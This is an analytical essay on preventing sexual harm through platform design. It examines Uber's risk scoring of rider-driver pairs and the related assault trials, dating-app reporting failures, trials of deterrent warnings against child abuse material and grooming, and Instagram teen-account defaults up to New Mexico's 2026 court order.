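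### Predicting a rare event

In the Los Angeles test, S-RAD "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service, according to an internal report that Steel quotes. How good that result is depends on the share of trips S-RAD flagged. A system that flagged 15% of trips at random would anticipate about 15% of assaults. If S-RAD flagged only 1% of trips, the assault rate among those trips was 15 times the average.

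A lawyer in the Phoenix trial suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported assaults by blocking the highest-scoring 10% of trips. If half of the assaults do occur in that group, its assault rate is nine times that of the other trips, which would make the score very informative. Even so, about 99,999 in 100,000 of the blocked trips would have ended without a report of serious assault.

Blocking trips also wouldn't prevent every assault that occurs on them. Nilles argues that refusing all late-night requests from bars would strand people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home. This is a strong argument against refusing the ride, but a weaker one against sending a different driver. Changing the driver could still mean a longer wait, which is dangerous if a drunk passenger spends it alone on the pavement. Uber would have to compare the risk of the longer wait with the risk avoided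 by changing drivers.

According to an internal document from 2024, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Some trips will always have higher risk scores than others, and sometimes the riskiest driver is the only one nearby, so this alone doesn't prove a malfunction. It would be more worrying if a much safer match was available with little extra delay.

### Fairness to drivers

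A risk score can also harm drivers who have done nothing wrong. The Intercept's *Uber Patents Reveal Experiments With Predictive Algorithms to Identify Risky Drivers* describes patents for scoring drivers' safety. One associated a "heavy accent" with low-quality service, and another treated people who drive at night as less safe than those who drive by day. Jeremy Gillula, a former project director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that race may correlate with working hours, for instance if driving is someone's second job. Drivers also said passengers rated them lower because of their race or religion.

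Uber told The Intercept that it had no products tied to those patents, so they don't describe S-RAD. But the concern about working hours applies to S-RAD too, because a model that never receives a driver's race can still disadvantage a group through the hours its members work. Uber hired an outside firm to look for such effects and says the firm found minimal impact by gender, race or ethnicity on passengers' waiting times or on drivers' trips and earnings.

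Leaving out complaints protects drivers from prejudiced passengers but discards useful evidence. According to internal documents, most offenders, whether drivers or passengers, were men with low ratings and earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. A mild measure, such as sending a driver to a different passenger, needs less evidence than a ban, as is also true for suspected scam advertisers.

### Safety measures that Uber delayed

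S-RAD leaves the passenger alone with the driver, so it doesn't supply a guardian, though cameras might. Steel reports that Uber began exploring them in 2014 and found that the threat of recording could deter misconduct even when the camera was off. In 2017, its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, proposed cheap cameras that would record trips by default, and staff judged the plan feasible and cost-effective. Uber decided not to require them, largely because imposing equipment on drivers could weaken its claim that they are independent contractors. Nilles replied that practical problems and privacy mattered as much as drivers' employment status. Uber does let drivers record video, and both drivers and passengers can record audio.

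Uber also found that pairing female drivers with female passengers made rides much safer for both. It introduced a version of this pairing in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but delayed it in the United States because it feared political reaction and discrimination lawsuits, which it estimated could cost over $100 million. It approved a U.S. pilot program for November 2024 but postponed it days after the presidential election. In July 2025, it announced tests in three cities. Nilles said the company had needed time to consider the legal and cultural issues and build a reliable service.

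The fear of lawsuits had some basis, since male drivers sued both Uber and Lyft over these programmes. Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge sent the claims to arbitration and then dismissed the suits at the drivers' request. The suits therefore didn't settle whether such matching is lawful.

Uber also withheld information that might have helped passengers protect themselves. It knew that attacks clustered late at night, at weekends and near bars, but left the timing out of its safety reports. One presentation warned of "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles said the company had not wanted to push people towards drunk driving or unsafe walks. Both reasons may have influenced the decision, but a passenger who knew the pattern could still have taken the ride and asked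 a friend to follow it on the app.

One passenger's account suggests that a driver could be deterred by knowing someone else is following the ride. An 18-year-old student said in a deposition that a driver who was assaulting her in 2016 stopped after her phone kept buzzing and she told him her parents were tracking her location. Uber's automated checks, by contrast, depend on the passenger responding. In Houston in 2023, a ride that should have taken 22 minutes lasted about five hours. Uber sent the passenger two notifications and a recorded call, but she was intoxicated and didn't answer. She later reported that the driver had raped her. He had already received two complaints about inappropriate comments.

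### Pair scores in court

More than 3,000 passengers have sued Uber over alleged sexual assault or misconduct by drivers. Courts chose some of these cases for early trials to test the arguments.

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 2025 | Jury found Uber negligent, but not a substantial cause of the harm |
| Phoenix, February 2026 | Jury awarded $8.5 million because the driver appeared to act for Uber, but rejected negligence and defective design |
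| Charlotte, April 2026 | Jury awarded $5,000 after the judge ruled that Uber had a duty to transport passengers safely |

In the Phoenix case, Jaylynn Dean said her driver had raped her in November 2023, when she was 19 and drunk. S-RAD had scored the match at 0.81, above the late-night average for the area, and Uber didn't tell her. Wong testified that a warning would not have been practical and that the score is not a probability. He is right that 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance of assault, but Uber can use a score that only ranks pairs to identify a safer driver.

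The jurors heard about the score and still found no negligence. One told reporters that the driver had shown no obvious warning signs when Uber took him on, according to Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*. That explanation is about accepting him as a driver, not matching him with this passenger. Uber's lawyers said he had top ratings and no criminal record. The Copper Courier reported that Dean's lawyers alleged Uber had received an earlier sexual assault complaint about him and retroactively invalidated it.

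Dean's lawyers also called the app defective because women couldn't request a female driver, as they could on Lyft. Uber answered that Dean had the Lyft app but chose Uber, according to the Daily Journal. However, she didn't have Uber's information about the risk of her ride when she made that choice.

The score alone doesn't show whether Uber could have sent a safer driver. In May 2026, Judge Charles Breyer ordered the company to disclose, for every new case and at least 200 existing ones, the other available drivers' scores, gender, and distance or waiting time. With this information, a court could see whether Uber passed over a safer driver to save two minutes or had no reasonable alternative.

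Researchers would also need the same information for ordinary trips. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether Uber passed over safer drivers more often before harmful trips than before harmless ones.

### Whether a known risk creates a duty

Uber is a place manager with unusual control because it chooses who meets whom. Neither the driver nor the passenger can see the other possible matches, so only Uber can choose a safer one. This gives it a stronger duty to protect them than a company that lists drivers and lets passengers choose. If a much safer driver is two minutes further away, sending the riskier one is hard to defend. If no other driver is available, Uber need not always refuse the ride, since it could have a person monitor the trip and call if something goes wrong.

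Making the score itself the source of the duty could discourage companies from measuring risk, because calculating scores would create evidence against them, and a company that never did so could say it hadn't known.

Judge Breyer's ruling in the Charlotte case avoids much of this problem. He found that Uber was a common carrier under North Carolina law, meaning a business that transports the public for a fee. A carrier breaches its duty when a driver assaults a passenger, whether the driver is an employee or a contractor (Brown, 2026, *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims*). Uber is therefore liable whether or not it scored the ride, so it gains nothing by not scoring rides and has a financial reason to use the score well. That incentive is weak if juries award only $5,000, although the judge in that case had limited damages to the 24 hours around the incident.

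The rulings don't yet establish a general duty to act on a pair's score. Uber said it would appeal both federal verdicts. Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reported that the company settled with a Texas woman just before opening statements in the next scheduled trial.

### Dating users who stayed visible after reports

A dating service also receives complaints and decides who sees whom. But its users meet away from the app, so unlike a ride-hailing company, it has no route or journey time to check, and it usually learns of an assault only if somebody reports it.

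In February 2025, the Dating Apps Reporting Project, a group of journalists working with The Markup, the Guardian and The 19th, published an investigation of Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge. They found that users reported for assault could stay visible on the company's apps, and that the apps had promoted reported users. In the most prominent case, a woman reported a Denver cardiologist to Hinge in 2020, but he was still meeting women through dating apps more than two years later. A jury has since convicted him of drugging and sexually assaulting several women. Match Group responded that it takes every report of misconduct seriously and removes accounts that break its rules.

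An engagement optimizer could produce this result if it ranks profiles by likes and replies while a separate team handles reports. An attractive profile would then keep its high rank no matter how many women had reported the man behind it.

The investigation relied on individual cases and internal information, so it can't establish how often this happens or whether the apps show reported users more than others. Match Group could find out by comparing how often its apps displayed each profile in the month before and the month after a first report of assault. It could also count reports from people who matched with the user after that first report. These would be the most serious failures, because the app introduced these pairs after the company had received a warning.

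A dating service can stop promoting a profile while someone reviews a complaint about it. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, but an innocent user would lose only a few days of attention. Uber's argument about stranded passengers doesn't apply here, because withholding a match doesn't leave anyone without a way home.

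## What trials of situational crime prevention have found

When Uber sends a different driver, it changes the circumstances in which an offence could happen without trying to change anybody's character. Situational crime prevention follows the same approach. Ronald Clarke and other criminologists have sorted its 25 techniques into five groups:

| Group | Physical example | Online example |
|---|---|---|
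| Increase the effort | Entry phones on blocks of flats | Software that installs its own security updates |
| Increase the risks | Better street lighting | A button for reporting illegal posts |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Cancelling stolen card numbers before anyone uses them |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Slowing down replies in a heated discussion |
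| Remove excuses | Roadside boards that show drivers their speed | A notice that the material someone wants is illegal |

The physical examples come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. Ife and colleagues suggest the automatic updates and user reports.

Clarke and Derek Cornish published this version in 2003 in reply to the psychologist Richard Wortley, according to Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*. Wortley had argued that a setting can prompt people to offend as well as give them the chance to, which is why the list has a group for provocations. He later helped run several trials of online warnings.

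### Evidence from physical places

Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who counted crimes both at the place that changed and at places where offenders might have gone instead. After San Diego redesigned a trolley stop, robberies and assaults there fell, and violent crime didn't move to other stops. Crime at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles fell after security improved in the early 1990s, with no sign of a rise in other robberies. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes both cases. Other changes at the time could have contributed to either result, so a pattern across many evaluations is more convincing.

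Guerette and Bowers (2009) checked 102 evaluations for displacement and for its opposite, the spread of benefits, in which crime also falls among places or targets that the measure didn't cover. This can happen when offenders don't know exactly where the new risk ends.

| Where the effect might appear | Checks | Displacement | Spread of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
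| Another type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the original reduction in crime with the amount that moved elsewhere. On average, the measures still reduced crime overall. For example, if new locks prevent 40 burglaries in one street but lead to 10 more in the next, there are still 30 fewer burglaries.

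In the checks that didn't concern movement to another place, displacement appeared 28% of the time and the spread of benefits 17%. The two look equally common overall only because nearly half of all checks concerned movement to another place. For a platform that protects some children and not others, the main concern is movement to another target, and there too displacement was more common than the spread of benefits. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" either effect, so the percentages don't show how large the effects were.

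Researchers can also miss displacement if offenders move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that is harder to detect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders who move tend to choose familiar places near where they offended before. Online, a similar service may be one click away, so results from physical places may understate how easily offenders can move.

### How few online measures have had a controlled trial

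Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2022), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and found that most research applying the approach to cybercrime used only a few of its 25 techniques. Ho's later thesis, *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) to Prevent Cybercrimes* (2024), lists a lack of robust experiments among the gaps in the research.

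*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from the Dutch criminology institute NSCR, had used stricter criteria and found even less. It included only studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. The only studies that qualified were experiments with warning banners.

Warnings also act at a different stage from recommendations. In the harm formula, a warning to a possible offender mainly lowers the chance of an attempt (A) and does not change the number of exposures (E). The trials are therefore better evidence that people respond to changes in an online setting than that changing a recommender would reduce crime.

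### Warnings to people seeking sexual material

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested warnings on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They built a working fitness website for young Australian men and placed a fake advertisement on it for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger. This was a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. When someone clicked the advertisement, software randomly sent them either straight to the entrance of a fake pornography site or to one of four warnings first. The researchers counted how many of the 419 people tried to enter the site.

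Of the 100 people who received no warning, 73% tried to enter. Among those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest, 48% tried, a relative drop of about a third. The odds ratio for turning back was 2.99, which can be misread as a drop of two-thirds. A warning that police could trace users' internet addresses had an odds ratio of 2.64. These two warnings were more effective than the other two, which described possible harm to the viewer or to the people in the pictures.

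Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Some of the 528 people who clicked on the advertisement saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The share who tried to enter the site was 60% with no warning, 43% with a written warning and 38% with the same warning plus an animation of an arrest. Compared with no warning, the odds ratios for turning back were 1.98 for the written warning and 2.45 for the animated one. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

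The group sizes are a concern because the control group had only 102 people, while the other two had 177 and 249. Prichard and colleagues explain that their randomisation method didn't guarantee equal groups. But if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a control group this small would occur less than once in a billion trials. Either the chances were unequal, which would be harmless, or the system lost some people after assigning them, which could bias the result.

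*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), a third trial, compared deterrent messages (threats) with therapeutic messages (offers of help) among 474 people who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography. About three-quarters of the control group tried to enter the site, compared with between 35% and 47% of the groups that saw warnings. The odds of trying to enter were 5.02 times as high in the control group as in the group that saw a deterrent message with a picture. The corresponding odds ratios were 4.06 for a text-only therapeutic message and 3.05 for a therapeutic message with a picture.

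These odds ratios imply that 73% of the third trial's 100 control participants tried to enter, the same percentage as in the first trial. The two papers may therefore share a control group. If they do, their results are less independent than they appear, and a control group that tried to enter unusually often would make the warnings in both papers look more effective than they are.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, rates the warnings "Effective" on the basis of the first two trials. Those trials assigned people at random, so the rating is reasonable for the behaviour they measured, which was a single click. But none of the trials included a neutral screen that only interrupted people, so some may have turned back because of the extra step or the moment to reconsider, whatever the message said.

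### Warnings and a chatbot on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning in the United Kingdom whenever a user's search suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022, it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten replies that directed people to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues studied the results up to August 2023. Four of the five authors had also worked on the Australian trials.

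The share of searches that triggered the warning fell over the period. The evaluation also compared three Julys:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off for most of the month | 0.088% |

The fall of about 20% from the first July to the second could be part of a general decline. The rise of about 9% a year later is better evidence that the chatbot reduced these searches, because it goes against that decline. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share of triggering searches didn't differ significantly from its level before the chatbot was first introduced, though this comparison used only a few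 weeks of data.

The evaluation can't show how much the warning itself achieved, because Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before February 2021. They found that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, and suggested that these users had desisted. But many might have made only one such search anyway, out of curiosity or by accident. A return visit in a private browser window could also count as a new session.

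Few users went on to seek help. The chatbot appeared between 2.2 and 2.8 million times, depending on the count. It led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one visit per 5,000 appearances. Helpline staff identified 46 people who had apparently come through the project and who made at least 68 contacts in total. The chatbot was busiest at 10pm, when the helpline was closed. Even so, it brought in about a fifth of the new visitors to the charity's website, and a service can be worth running if it stops a few people from abusing children.

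Interest in the chatbot declined, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it. In *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* (2026), some potential users of a planned app for blocking abuse material similarly wanted to be able to change its messages to avoid becoming "numb" to them.

*Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) reports that the charity that runs Stop It Now has planned a second version of the chatbot. Pornhub could measure the new chatbot's effect by showing everyone the warning but giving only a random half of users the new chatbot.

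### Warnings to computer intruders and attackers

Researchers have also tested banners on people who break into computers. They set up decoy machines, waited for intruders and randomly assigned each one to see a threat, a neutral message or, in some experiments, nothing. The neutral message provided the comparison that the Australian trials lacked.

NSCR describes the results as mixed. Some banners reduced the number of intrusions, repeat intrusions or commands entered, while others had no effect. The clearest result was that intruders spent significantly less time in the system. Shorter intrusions could limit the damage, but an intruder who already knows what to steal may not need long.

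Another project used banners to discourage young people from launching denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attacks had been rising and then levelled off. This is promising but weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because something else could have stopped the rise. The factsheet gives no sample or effect sizes for any of the computer-crime studies.

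### A trial on a Japanese chat service

The trial closest to offender–target matching took place on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat service whose users are mostly young women. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, based it explicitly on routine activity theory. A model used each person's contacts and activity to predict who was likely to commit grooming-related rule violations or be targeted by them. From February to June 2022, the service messaged up to 200 high-risk users a day, and researchers compared them with similar users in a randomly chosen control group. More than 24,000 people took part.

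Everyone received the same message, because the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish offenders from targets. A manipulated child who sends a picture, for example, also breaks the rules. The message told users that their behaviour resembled that of people who had got into trouble, and reminded users not to share contact details, arrange meetings or send pictures of themselves.

Among women, the message reduced violations by 22% in the first two weeks and by 11% to 16% in later periods up to 12 weeks. Women also became 26% less likely to be targeted by violations in direct messages, though only for the first two weeks, and 11% less likely in avatar chat over the first four weeks. The researchers suggest that leaving a chat room is easier than ending contact with an established friend.

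Among men, violations fell by 11% in the first two weeks, but the drop was not statistically significant, and there was no clear reduction later. Takano and colleagues conclude that the message didn't affect men. That may be too strong for the first two weeks, since the trial included only about half as many men as women and could have missed a modest effect. The trial also measured only violations that moderators found, so it couldn't distinguish offenders who stopped from those who became more careful.

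### Whether leaving motives alone matters

Critics object that situational prevention ignores why people offend. Someone who leaves after seeing a warning may still want the material and look for it again next week.

Defenders reply that much offending doesn't depend on a strong, lasting desire. When policing and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade instead of moving elsewhere, because they had done it mainly as an easy way to earn money. Scanlan and colleagues cite research showing that many new users of child sexual abuse material had no previous sexual attraction to children. Changing the setting can also lead people to treatment, as reThink was meant to do.

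The 2024 Australian trial tested part of this and found that an offer of help can stop people at the moment of choice. It didn't follow them to see whether they accepted help or lost interest in the material. A trial could measure whether people accept help by randomly assigning messages and counting contacts with a helpline. Measuring whether they lose interest would require following them for months, which is difficult when researchers have promised them anonymity.

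Warnings may work without changing attitudes. In *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention*, Westfal and von Heyden (2026) randomly showed 2,019 adults in Spain and Portugal a neutral message or one of three short prevention messages. The prevention messages affected people's feelings but not their knowledge, stigma towards people at risk or intention to seek information. The participants were members of the general public who were not looking for illegal material, so the result doesn't contradict the Australian ones. It suggests that the timing of a warning and the risk it describes may matter more than any lasting change in attitudes.

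### Offenders who adapt

Determined offenders may ignore a warning, find a way around it or move to another service. Ife and colleagues describe cybercrime prevention as an arms race. The image-sharing trial suggests that warnings mainly stop less determined people. Of those who continued past a warning to the site's entrance, 79% tried to enter, compared with 64% of those who arrived without seeing one. On Pornhub, about 0.15% of the sessions that triggered a warning went on to trigger more than seven warnings.

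Stopping less determined people still prevents harm, and evidence from physical places suggests that displacement rarely cancels the whole benefit. The online trials can't confirm that this is also true on the internet, because the researchers didn't know whether people who left the fake pornography site gave up or opened another one. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about Pornhub.

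A company with several services could test for displacement. Aylo, which operates Pornhub and owns other pornography sites, could randomly assign users to different warnings on one site and count their searches on all its sites, though this would reduce their privacy. If a warning cut searches on the first site by 100 and raised them by 30 on the others, the net reduction across Aylo's sites would be 70. The trial would not detect users who moved to another company's site, and it would need to run long enough for users to learn how to avoid the warnings.

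### Who has to do the safety work

The list of 25 techniques includes precautions for potential victims, such as going out in a group at night, and telephone directories that don't reveal which subscribers are women. Such precautions can reduce crime, but they take time, visibility or freedom from the people at risk and make it easy to blame those who don't follow them.

The Pigg Party trial gives this objection some support. Women who received the message used the service slightly less at night, when most violations happened, with median use about 10% below the control group's. Men's use didn't change significantly. The researchers believe that avoiding those hours was part of what made the women safer, but they didn't test this. If they are right, some of the benefit came from potential targets restricting their own activity while likely offenders carried on as before.

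The message seems to have placed little burden on users, since it didn't measurably reduce the number of days they used the service. Situational prevention can also put the work on the people who run a business instead of on victims, as with identity cards for taxi drivers or a second clerk in a convenience store. A platform can do the same by making accounts private by default. A trial can measure the burden on potential targets by recording what they stop doing as well as how often they come to harm, though its results can't settle who ought to bear that burden.

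## Which preventive designs carry over to recommenders and AI assistants

Few teenagers turn on safety settings themselves. Only 0.08% of young Instagram users used an optional tool for limiting comments and messages from strangers, according to an internal figure in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' brief against Meta. To protect most of them, a platform therefore has to change the system for everyone. It can change whom it suggests, what strangers see, who can send a message, or what the ranking rewards.

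### Removing children from adults' suggestions

The most direct design keeps children's accounts out of the suggestions shown to adults who have no accepted link with them. This lowers E, the number of exposures in the harm formula. The platform doesn't have to identify dangerous adults, so an offender can't get around the design by behaving well for a while. Search, shared groups and videos in feeds can still lead an adult to a child.

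The rule is a minor inconvenience for an aunt or a football coach, who has to spend a few seconds looking for a child by name. It is more awkward for people around 18, since a pupil who turns 18 in September may no longer be shown classmates who turn 18 the following June. A platform could allow a small age gap, but it would then have to rely on the ages people give.

Meta's 2019 figures show that there was plenty of exposure to remove, but not how much contact the rule would prevent.

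### Private accounts and the 2019 proposal

A private account shows its posts only to followers its owner has approved. If a child's account is private, a stranger learns less about the child and has to ask before following.

In autumn 2019, Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. Teenagers who had switched from public to private were very certain that their younger siblings and cousins should start that way. But according to Meta's research plan, private accounts could still receive many unwanted messages, tags and mentions. The researcher in charge therefore recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and letting only connected accounts tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

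According to the school districts' brief, Meta's growth team estimated that private defaults would cost Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta also knew, the districts allege, that the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented in a year for each monthly user lost:

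(5.4 million × 365) / 1.5 million ≈ 1,314

Both numbers are forecasts, and the brief draws too specific a conclusion from the first. It multiplies 5.4 million by 365 to conclude that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But it introduces the 5.4 million figure as unwanted interactions in general, which could include messages from other teenagers. Some of the reduction might also have come from teenagers using Instagram less, which would have reduced welcome messages too.

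In April 2020, Meta's leaders decided against new defaults. Two researchers then wrote a note defending the decision, arguing that limits would prevent new users from forming positive connections with people they didn't know. The districts say the leaders asked for this justification after deciding, and private messages suggest that the researchers disagreed with it. The argument still has some merit, since a teenager with a rare illness may find others like them only among strangers. But it is a better argument for letting teenagers change the setting than for making every account public at the start.

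Meta considered private defaults again in August 2020, and its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching them. Only the growth team opposed them, because it expected 2.2% fewer teenagers to be using the service each day after five years. Meta didn't launch them that year.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists private defaults for new users under 16 in the United States, and under 18 in some other countries, among the company's measures from 2021. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that this wasn't a true default. New users saw a screen asking them to choose between a public and a private account, with "private" already selected. Existing teenage users kept their settings. Meta's *Protecting Teens and Their Privacy on Facebook and Instagram* (2022) announced more private default settings for new Facebook users under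 16, but the company didn't make all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default until the end of 2024.

One employee complained that the 2021 version had a terrible effect on engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". This is the closest the brief comes to a measured result. It is only one remark about a weak version of the design, and the metrics may have covered only violations that Meta detected. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 5.4 million as a demonstrated effect of private accounts.

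### Limits on messages, and mutual friends

In August 2018, Guy Rosen of Meta wrote to Adam Mosseri that the worst harm follows when someone looks up a girl, messages her and starts a conversation. A limit on messages from strangers interrupts that sequence. In the harm formula, the limit mainly lowers A, the chance that an exposure leads to an attempt.

Meta's 2021 limit missed senders whose age the company couldn't predict, senders who had given no age, and some senders outside the United States who said they were teenagers. The limit was a sound idea, but Meta applied it only to people it could confidently classify as adults. Blocking everyone it couldn't confidently classify as a teenager would have closed most of these gaps, but would also have blocked some real teenagers.

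Even under a complete message limit, the child can still start the conversation. If a teenager follows an adult the app suggested, the two may no longer count as strangers. Message limits therefore work better when the platform also stops suggesting unknown adults to teenagers.

Requiring mutual friends lowers E, and it may lower U, the chance that no guardian stops an attempt, if the friend knows both people. Snapchat's search beyond friends of friends raised friendships made through suggestions by 5% to 10%, so requiring mutual friends for teenagers alone would probably reduce those friendships by less than that overall. Requiring several mutual friends would make it harder for an offender to move from one pupil to the rest of a class, but it would also exclude a new pupil who has added only two classmates. No trial has compared how much harm follows under each threshold.

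### Suspicious accounts and warnings

A platform can also stop suggesting accounts that have shown suspicious behavior. As with risky drivers, this needs less evidence than a ban, because an innocent adult who no longer appears in teenagers' suggestions will hardly notice.

Instagram's former head of safety testified that Meta would suspend an account only at its 17th violation of the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation. Even if there are good reasons to be cautious about suspending accounts, one confirmed violation of these rules is enough to stop recommending an account to children.

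If a platform never suggests children to adults, removing suspicious adults adds little protection against that kind of suggestion. Removal still matters for suggestions of adults to children and for suggestions that introduce offenders to each other. Its main limit is that it can't happen until an account has a record, and an offender's new account has none.

Warnings at first contact cost little, and the Pigg Party trial suggests that they can reduce some violations for a few weeks. Their effect also depends on the platform giving the child something useful to do. Meta staff wanted to tell teenagers that they could report disappearing messages but had only a short time to do so. According to the same former head of safety, the company declined because the team that would review the reports lacked the resources.

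### A harm penalty in the ranking

All of these designs restrict what the ranking system can do without changing what it aims for. A harm penalty changes the aim. In a simple version, the system would score each suggestion as

score = P(follow) − λ × P(harmful contact)

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. Suppose an offender has a 10% chance of following a child's account and a 2% chance of following a colleague's. The chance of harmful contact is 1% for the child and practically zero for the colleague. With λ at 5, the child scores 0.05 and the colleague 0.02, so the child still ranks first. The order changes only when λ passes 8.

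A λ of 8 treats one harmful contact as no worse than eight missed follows, and few people would accept that exchange. But with λ at 1,000, a harmless cousin with a 30% chance of a follow and a predicted risk of 1 in 2,000 scores −0.2 and drops out of the recommendations. To avoid this, the system would have to distinguish reliably between a risk of 1 in 2,000 and one of 1 in 200,000, using the few reported and confirmed cases.

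Arvind Narayanan suggested to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court that Meta could give safety more weight, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. Uber's scoring of drivers and passengers shows that a company can include predicted harm in a matching system, although the effect of the scoring remains uncertain. For friend suggestions, the penalty is the least tested of these designs. It makes the most sense for pairs that a platform can't simply exclude, such as two adults or two teenagers.

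### Independent tests of Instagram Teen Accounts

Meta combined several of these measures in its Teen Accounts. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reports an independent 2025 test by Arturo Béjar and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They set up accounts posing as a teenager, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenager trying to reach young users, then checked whether each safety feature did what Meta had promised.

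Meta's list had 53 entries, and the testers examined 47 of them:

| Rating | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

The 64% is a share of features, all weighted equally, so a discontinued reminder to take a break counts as much as private accounts do. It also combines features that address contact with strangers, unsuitable content and time spent. It therefore doesn't mean that Teen Accounts fail 64% of the time. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws on social media, and Béjar has testified against Meta, but anyone with a few test accounts can check most of the findings.

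Meta objected in particular to a test in which the testers sent a message encouraging the recipient to commit suicide, and Instagram neither filtered it nor attached a warning. Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* reports Meta's reply that it had intended the tool to filter only message requests. That may explain why the message got through. It also means that the filter stops working once a teenager accepts a request, and most grooming happens after that.

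A later assessment by the firm Alice was more favourable. According to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds*, Instagram blocked searches for mature terms more often than a competitor did, and teenagers couldn't loosen their content setting without a parent's permission. Alice also found that Meta's systems had missed a few accounts that regularly shared unsuitable material. Meta updated the systems, and Alice retested them and confirmed that they worked. Retesting is good practice, but the assessment dealt more with what teenagers see than with who reaches them.

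Neither test measured whether fewer adults contacted teenagers. Meta could have measured this when it extended Teen Accounts to the rest of the world a year after the launch. It could have surveyed teenagers about unwanted advances before and after the change, in countries that already had Teen Accounts and in those about to get them.

### What the New Mexico court ordered

The New Mexico judgment of August 2026 required Meta to adopt several of these designs in that state. Teenagers' Instagram accounts must be private by default. Facebook users under 18 can, by default, be friends only with other users under 18. Adults may not message users under 18 unless the two are connected, and Meta must disable all of an adult's accounts after a single offence of sexually exploiting a child.

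The central rule, in paragraph 143, is that Meta may never recommend the account of someone under 18 to an unconnected adult. Adults may still search for a particular child, so that relatives and friends can find each other.

Yet in paragraphs 171 to 173 the same judge refused to order anything about the design of Meta's algorithms. The two decisions are compatible because they concern different steps of the recommender. Meta already filters blocked accounts out of a list of suggestions, and it can obey paragraph 143 by adding one more check to that filter, without changing how the model predicts follows. The state's other requests would have changed what the model optimizes for.

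The judge stopped at the filter for practical and legal reasons. He considered the state's requests on algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". An inspector can count how many children Meta suggested to unconnected adults last month, and that number should be zero, but no similar count shows whether an algorithm gives safety enough weight. The judge compared controlling the algorithms to putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution.

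He also thought changing how the algorithms display content would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A ban on introducing two people interferes much less with what anyone can say or read, though suggesting accounts and displaying content overlap somewhat, since a suggested account leads to that account's posts.

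The central rule stops Meta from showing children to unknown adults, but it does not stop Instagram from suggesting unknown adults to children, which is what happened in the 2022 audit that the school districts describe. The message limits and stronger warnings that the judge ordered in paragraph 151 provide some protection, but a teenager can still follow a suggested adult.

### Why age assurance decides how well the rules work

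A filter can remove only the accounts it identifies as children's. The school districts' brief cites internal estimates that at least 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults, and some estimates put the share at 60%. Instagram didn't ask new users for a date of birth until December 2019.

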